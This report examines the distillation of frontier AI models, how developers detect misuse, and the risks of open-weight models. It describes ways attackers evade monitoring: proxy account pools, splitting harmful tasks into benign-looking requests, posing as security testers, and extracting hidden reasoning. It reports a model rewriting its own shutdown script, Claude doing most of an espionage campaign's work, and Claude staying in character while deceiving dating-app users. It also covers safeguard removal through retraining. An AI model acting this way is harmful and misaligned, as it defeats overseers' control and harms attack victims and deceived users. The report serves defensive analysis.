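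The agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks the current one. They also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of programmers. They advise developers to look for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business from accounts that don't belong to a large business.

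Anthropic's September report covers campaigns it had detected since February, and its figures are much larger than the earlier ones.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
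| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The table can't show how fast distillation is growing, because some of the increase may come from better detection and the biggest campaign belongs to a company that was not included in that total.

Daily traffic per account differed greatly between these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

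Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognise by their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers. These requests came from real people with varied problems, so a search for repeated prompts would find little. The customers' private data went to Anthropic along with their questions, probably without their knowledge.

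Laboratories can also get Claude's answers through intermediaries. SenseTime's training data included conversations between ordinary users and Claude, bought from resellers who had provided the access and logged the conversations. Anthropic could see those conversations happen, but could not tell from them who would later buy them. SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. According to the same report, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

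Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against such networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in the new pool were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it can remove them all together. However, the copying continues while Anthropic investigates, and a shared pool makes it easier to blame the wrong company.

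### Four prompts from each account

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign with even less activity per account. The operators wanted protected reasoning, the model's record of how it worked through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts fitting the pattern from 4,000 users, an average of four each over two days. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it then stopped the operation completely.

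The content of the prompts revealed the campaign, because they were meant to get something that ordinary users don't ask for. No rule based on how much an account is used could have caught it. In that respect, OpenAI had an easier task than Anthropic had with the data-analyst prompts. The campaign still lasted four weeks, and most of the growth in accounts came in the last few days.

OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations. It banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its monitoring and fixed the flaw the operators had used. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, after OpenAI had stopped the campaign, so others may still have been able to exploit the weakness after OpenAI blocked the accounts.

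### Sharing signals between companies

OpenAI found the same flaw in other companies' models and passed information to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, such as internet addresses, with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. These indicators can help another company recognise the same operator.

Sharing information between companies matters because someone copying a model can spread their activity over several companies as easily as over several accounts. If an operator uses the same card to pay for five accounts at each of four companies, each company sees five accounts on one card, which could belong to a small business. Together, the companies would see 20 accounts spread across four rival suppliers, all used to ask the same kind of question.

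A defence at one company can send an attacker to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 but gave up when its safeguards interfered. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged both to have weaker safeguards.

Competition law may limit how much the companies tell each other. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites unnamed people who say AI companies are unsure what antitrust rules allow them to share. The site is a weak source, but the worry is plausible, because rivals who exchange lists of customers to refuse could be accused of collusion if a listed customer turned out to be innocent.

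### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had made distillation attacks on Claude much less effective. It cited "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data.

The new defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic now gives users summaries and, with its newest models, also restricts what new customers' software can do with the reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract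 the full reasoning.

Anthropic sets stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Anthropic's announcement is ambiguous about what decreased. Its one-line description refers to the "rate of distillation", while the text refers to the amount of data harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a more precise claim from the company, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. That count excludes final answers and summaries of reasoning, which a copier can also train on.

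Cutting reasoning tokens by 99% therefore reduces a copier's gain by less than 99%. Suppose the student in the Opus 4.8 experiment would have scored 60% without Claude's help. Full reasoning then added 20.4 points and the summaries added 11.8, so a copier with only the summaries would keep 58% of the benefit. The real share depends on the student's actual starting score.

The figure also depends on how much extraction Anthropic can recognise. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, is careful to call it a reduction in "suspected" extraction. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the amounts a developer detects before and after a new defence, and let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the shares of all extraction that it detects at those times. The true amounts, $H_0$ and $H_1$, are then related by

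$$\frac{H_1}{H_0}=\frac{M_1}{M_0}\times\frac{d_0}{d_1}$$

If the developer detects the same share of extraction throughout, the measured reduction equals the true one. But suppose it used to detect 90% of extraction and now detects only 9%, because the copiers have moved to methods it doesn't know. A measured reduction of 99% would then mean a true reduction of 90%, and a measured reduction of 90% would mean no true reduction. This example is deliberately extreme, and there is no sign that Anthropic's detection has worsened that much. Its new classifiers may well have improved detection, in which case the true reduction would be larger than the measured one.

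A red team could run test attacks to roughly estimate the share detected, but the estimate would not cover conversations that laboratories buy from resellers, or distillers who have left Claude for another company's model. Anthropic warns that attackers will move to less protected models unless other developers also build defences.

The effect may not last, either. Anthropic reports that one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Figures from the first weeks of a new defence can't show how well it will hold up against such a persistent opponent.

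### Denials, motives and missing evidence

China's government has rejected the accusations. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model, and China replied that its AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). On 9 September the Ministry of Commerce answered the American agencies, calling the allegations baseless in fact and law and describing distillation as a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on the OpenAI case but published no reply.

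*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several independent researchers also had doubts, pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. OpenAI published no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. There is a case for secrecy, since copiers could learn from a full account which signals to avoid, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking who was responsible. OpenAI itself is unsure whether all the activity it saw was connected.

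Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American source models, and these came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download and query without an account.

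The most serious claim about Moonshot is that it trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was open to the public for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and researchers were discussing Kimi K3 by 23 July. That left at most about 25 days to collect the data and train on it. The claim is possible, because MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows that a company can collect data quickly, and the last stages of training can be short. But in its September report, Anthropic names Zhipu, not Moonshot, as the company that targeted Fable.

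Critics also question the accusers' motives. Chinese companies offer capable models free or at low prices, which takes business from American ones. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and used its February findings to argue for them. Critics also call the American companies hypocritical because they trained their own models on internet text, often without asking the people who wrote it. Just Security takes this objection seriously, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* raises it with some sarcasm.

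Large-scale copying through false accounts seems very likely, even though the companies reporting it have a motive to complain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and all three have reported such campaigns, including one that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. The evidence that a particular company directed a particular campaign is weaker, because only the accusers have seen it. How much the copying has helped Chinese models is even less certain, and Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure it.

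### What honest users pay

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because proxy services often posed as them. A traveller, or someone whose internet connection hides their location, could also trigger the identity check. People without suitable documents, or with good reason not to hand them over, may lose access.

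According to 许, the classifier against extraction has a false positive rate below 0.1%, so it may block up to 1,000 of every million harmless requests. Customers pay for those requests too. Some programmers have had to rewrite software for the new restrictions, and anyone who sees a summary instead of the full reasoning has less information for checking how Claude reached an answer.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. This could do more harm than refusing to answer, because a customer who is wrongly suspected may act on a slightly worse answer and has no reason to complain, whereas a refusal would show that something is wrong and let the customer appeal. If a company with a million customers wrongly suspected one in a thousand, 1,000 customers would get these worse answers.

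According to the same advisory, Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures. Very few honest users check answers that way, so distillers, the intended targets, may notice a subtle change more often than innocent customers do.

Independent safety testers are especially likely to be mistaken for people distilling a model. A benchmark sends thousands of prompts with the same structure on one narrow subject, often from a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. Developers use these signs to recognise distillation. If a developer altered its answers to such an account, the test results would not describe the model the public uses, and the tester could publish them without knowing.

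## Finding spies and criminals among ordinary users

Some customers use AI models to harm outsiders, for example by breaking into a company's network or running fake news sites. The developer usually has the best chance of noticing this misuse, but it has to find the attackers among millions of people doing ordinary work. Most public knowledge of it comes from reports that developers publish about accounts they have banned.

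### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

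The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After a person chose a target, the software divided the attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to keep.

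Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times arrived at a rate of several per second, but it doesn't explain how it measured the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and people for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and people for 5 to 20 minutes. People contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, although they made the most important decisions.

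Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off an alarm. It investigated over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them and alerting the authorities and affected organisations. It published its report in November. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. There is also evidence that the group gave other teams its access to some networks, and banning Claude accounts would not have removed that access.

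Anthropic responded by improving its cyberattack classifiers and expanding detection to cover new attack patterns. It also began to prototype a system for detecting autonomous attacks early, and to develop ways to investigate large operations spread across many places.

### Why each task looked like honest work

The group told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which involves many of the same requests as a real attack. The software also gave each copy of Claude only one part of the job, and each part "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", according to Anthropic.

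A detector that judges requests one at a time can lose a lot of evidence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one account in a million belongs to a spy, and spies make a certain kind of request three times as often as other users. One such request raises the odds that the account belongs to a spy to three in a million, which is still negligible. Ten different requests, each equally strong evidence, would multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, if they were independent. The chance that the account belongs to a spy would then be about 6%, high enough to justify a closer look.

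In practice, the requests are not independent. An honest tester who maps a network will normally go on to look for weaknesses in it, just as a spy would, so the second request adds little evidence of spying. The tester differs from the spy in having the network owner's permission, which the conversation may not show. Investigators therefore need other clues, such as one group attacking about 30 organisations in several countries. They can find such clues only by comparing many exchanges.

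Other groups have also split their work into ordinary-looking requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks. In another case, a Russian procurement manager asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was routine, but together they showed an attempt to get around European trade controls.

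### Doubts about the evidence

Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, particularly its claims about how much Claude had done alone. They also complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file names, that other defenders can search for in their own records.

The complaint was reasonable, because nobody outside the investigation can check the link to China or the 80% to 90% estimate without transcripts, victims' names or such traces. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims, but that doesn't explain why it published none of the attackers' internet addresses. Its September 2026 report gives indicators for many cases, including web domains and internet addresses. These help defenders recognise the attackers' equipment, but they don't show how much of the work a model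 did.

### What set off the investigations in 2026

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes seven kinds of harm: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The table compares five cases.

| Case | What started the investigation | How long the activity had run | Known harm before the ban |
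|---|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virus researchers access to Claude | A classifier blocked a request in May 2026 | Anthropic doesn't say | The classifier blocked the risky requests it saw, but the research continued |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from an outside investigative group | Anthropic doesn't say | Daily radio broadcasts |
| French-speaking political hacker | Anthropic doesn't say | About a month | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets, and the theft of 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
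| Dating apps with AI-run profiles | Anthropic doesn't say | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people chatted with AI profiles that the apps presented as human |
| Russian drone-swarm software | An internal investigation into suspected weapons work | From mid-May 2026, with no end date | Tests on real electronic components, but no known attack |

In the virus case, the blocked request was for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immunity. Investigators traced this one request to a platform that served dozens of researchers, some with military links, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

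No single conversation would have exposed the dating scheme. The standing instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no exchange showed that the company was charging people who thought they were talking to a human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still stayed in character.

In the drone case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one at random would most likely have seen nothing about weapons. The group began the project in mid-May and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August, so the work continued for at most three and a half months.

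Anthropic credits "internal investigations" with finding many of its other cases. The term could cover an automatic alarm, a search for a known pattern or an investigator's hunch, so outsiders can't tell which methods work best. The company gives more detail about an advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. The report covers bans from December onwards, so the network must have kept its access for at least 11 weeks after publishing those articles. Anthropic says it still acted before the network had built a real audience.

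Even a few hours' delay can be too long in a cyberattack. In one 2026 case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a company reviewed accounts once a day, a three-hour attack starting at a random time would end before the next review seven times out of eight. A daily review could limit later attacks from the same account, but only an automatic system could react fast enough to stop the first one.

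### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has also published cases without explaining how it found them. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China. One wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI quotes details from the operators' work reports, but doesn't say how it first noticed them or how long they had used ChatGPT.

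Neither campaign seems to have had much effect. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means the operation stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond its own community. Anthropic rated the Russian radio operation a four on the same scale because its material reached a broadcaster with real listeners.

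Some of OpenAI's investigations began with outside leads or public content. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company found a group in Cambodia running romance and investment scams after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank. OpenAI has also shared leads with others, and Anthropic used one to find an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

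Chat records may show only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes another Russian campaign, this time in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign set up a research centre and hired local staff who apparently didn't know who they were working for. The staff themselves wrote much of what the centre published, while the operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents.

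Google can also investigate from the victim's side, because it owns Mandiant, a company that organisations call in after a break-in. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases as well as activity on Google's Gemini models. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' tools. Google could therefore learn from a victim about an attack that raised no alarm on Gemini. Anthropic, by contrast, says it could see only how the group GTG-1002 used Claude.

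### Sorting through millions of conversations

Reading a million conversations at one minute each would take a person more than eight working years. Companies therefore use classifiers to flag suspicious conversations, and other software to look for patterns that appear only across several conversations.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for the second task. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how a language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. It then sorts the lists into groups. If $x_i$ is the list for conversation *i* and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average list in its group, the software looks for groups that make this total as small as possible:

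$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Another model gives each group a title and a description and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, because their descriptions might identify someone. Analysts can then see, for example, that many people are asking for help with job applications, without reading any conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues report that this method uncovered a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam intended to raise websites' search rankings. Repetition across accounts exposed the operators, as it did in some of the copying campaigns.

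Clustering is less suited to finding a single spy. A spy's requests to map a network would probably land in a large group with those of honest security testers, and an unusual request might land in a group too small to show. Making the groups smaller would reveal more unusual activity but give the people in them less privacy.

Reviewing whole accounts can find activity that clustering hides. Anthropic studied summaries of activity from 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in how they organised models to carry out an attack, and no longer in technical skill. The company then updated its classifiers and probes to detect this behaviour, which may be easier to see in an account's history than in one request.

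Human investigators handle the cases that need outside information. They traced the 70 fake news sites to one operator because the sites shared a hosting set-up. They also use models, and Anthropic says that Claude did much of the data analysis in the GTG-1002 investigation. Sometimes investigators search without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

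Account review works badly when an attacker uses someone else's account. The French-speaking hacker used stolen keys, which are the codes that let a customer's software query Claude. His requests were mixed with the owners' own, so a reviewer would have seen what seemed to be an ordinary business account that sometimes made very strange requests. Blocking the account would also have cut off the customer whose key was stolen.

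### Privacy and customers whose data is not kept

Anthropic acknowledges that protecting users' privacy makes safety monitoring harder. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio anonymises data when staff use it for research or to study overall patterns of use. But investigators can't identify which account to ban from anonymous results. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues therefore describe a version that keeps some account identifiers and limits the results to a small number of authorised staff.

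In the cases described in the September report, Anthropic's investigators saw employment contracts, private political plans and unpublished research proposals. Reading such material may be justified when the user is a spy, but an innocent person whose work looks suspicious could lose their privacy too. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers in its biological cases, along with their institutions and countries, because it doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm.

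Some businesses buy access with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't go back and read earlier ones. This removes much of the evidence needed to recognise a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking tasks.

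The virus researchers' platform took advantage of this by sending its traffic through a zero-retention service. Investigators learned about the platform partly because its developers did their own programming on accounts without that protection. After Anthropic banned the accounts it found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic now argues that it can offer advanced biological help safely only if it keeps some data and checks who its users are.

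As a compromise, the provider could delete the text but keep a count of blocked requests for each account. If the count rose suddenly, the provider could ask the customer for an explanation. But the count would leave out requests that the classifier had judged harmless, such as the separate parts of a divided task.

### When the law requires a report

Two American state laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but they would cover very little of the misuse in these cases. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

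Misuse by a customer counts mainly when it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 took place before the law applied, and it probably would not have counted anyway, because people approved the main steps and there is no public evidence of damage on that scale. The fake news sites and dating apps would be even further from meeting the definition.

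New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under both laws, the clock starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer could miss an attack for six months and still meet the deadline by reporting it promptly once discovered. The deadlines speed up reporting, but they don't require developers to find incidents sooner.

### Estimating how many attacks nobody noticed

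Published cases can't show how many attacks a company missed. Anthropic says it chose its examples because they were notable or new rather than typical. Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but it also includes only accounts the company caught. The study is consistent with a total of 1,040 such accounts, if Anthropic caught 80% of them, or 10,400, if it caught 8%.

Two of the nine influence investigations in the September report began with outside tips, which shows that a company's own detection misses some operations, or at least finds them later than others do. Because the nine are a selected group, that fraction is not an estimate of how often Anthropic's own systems miss operations.

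Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. A developer could do the same with two ways of finding attacks. If its own systems find $n_1$ operations, outside tips identify $n_2$, and *m* operations appear in both groups, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

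Suppose internal systems find 60 operations and tips identify 20, 12 of which the systems had also found. The estimated total is 100. The company knows of 68, so about 32 remain undiscovered.

To make this estimate, a company would have to record whether its own systems had already flagged an operation when a tip about it arrived. It would also need to keep checking whether they flagged it later, without letting the tip influence the result. Companies don't publish these figures, and a ban usually ends the activity before anyone can learn whether the internal systems would have caught it.

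The method also assumes that the two ways of finding attacks are independent. Careless attackers are probably easier for both internal systems and outsiders to notice, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Break-ins that investigators discover at the victim's end, as Mandiant does, would give a more independent comparison if the investigators could tell which model the attacker had used.

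## Models that anyone can download

Developers can catch spies and criminals by monitoring a model's live traffic only if they run the model themselves. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer monitor how it is used, and users can retrain it. Tests before release therefore have to cover how the model could behave after other people modify it, as well as how the original behaves.

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models released on 5 August 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

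### Why OpenAI retrained its own model for harm

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these figures describe only the released version. An attacker with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then teach it more about a dangerous subject. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, did both to gpt-oss-120b before its release.

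OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology or cybersecurity, with tools for browsing the web or running programs. OpenAI kept the retrained models private and published only an outline of the method.

The researchers assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's internal safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other downloadable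 models.

### What the tests found

The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

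Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. That many tries would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but not someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer.

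OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either subject. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored close to gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release. The researchers had not retrained the existing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This is the safer error for a release decision, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

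The tests could also have underestimated gpt-oss, because the training sets were small and the tools simple, and a real attacker might have put more work into both. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models can let small increases in dangerous ability add up. If developers allowed any release that raised the best open-weight score on a test of dangerous ability by no more than 3 points, ten releases in a row could raise the score by 30 points. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit, which is the purpose of the High threshold.

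### What ends at download

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

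A developer also has no accounts to ban when people run its model privately. It can supply filters with the weights, but users can leave them out. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the research organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them.

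Some open-weight models are too big for most people to run. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need 18 processors of a kind that can hold gpt-oss-120b on just one. Many users will rent access from a hosting company instead. That company can monitor them if it chooses, but an attacker can look for a host that doesn't.

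Hosted retraining is a middle case, because the developer still runs the retrained model and can withdraw it. But Casper and colleagues note that several studies removed a model's safeguards through hosted retraining services.

### How open-weight models behaved in 2026 tests

Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and other clients, tested six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker ability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

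The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each. With this many prompts, chance would shift the 44% by only about two points either way, so it does not explain the gap on this set. But each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover attacks spread across a conversation.

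A US government evaluation in July had more mixed results. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. Those tasks had no openly malicious wording, so its refusals seem to have depended more on how a request was worded than on what the result could do. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

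CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use, and tested the American models with their filters on. This is a reasonable way to compare the risk of misuse, because an attacker would face the same conditions, but it does not show how well Z.ai's own service is protected.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the cyberattack capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

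The Institute treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It doesn't assume the gap will stay the same. Closed models made a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and the open-weight models the Institute tested had not matched it.

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, which it has since done. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than attacking a well-protected company.

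Less than a year earlier, the gpt-oss researchers had seen no success in simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the conclusion that downloadable models were far from dangerous in cybersecurity needs regular retesting.

### What prompt tests leave out

A test like Scale's measures how willing a model is to help, but users can change that willingness in a model they download. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A commentary on terrorist misuse from the CTC at West Point, the US military academy's counter-terrorism centre, describes a pilot test that included altered open-weight models, which had almost no guardrails left.

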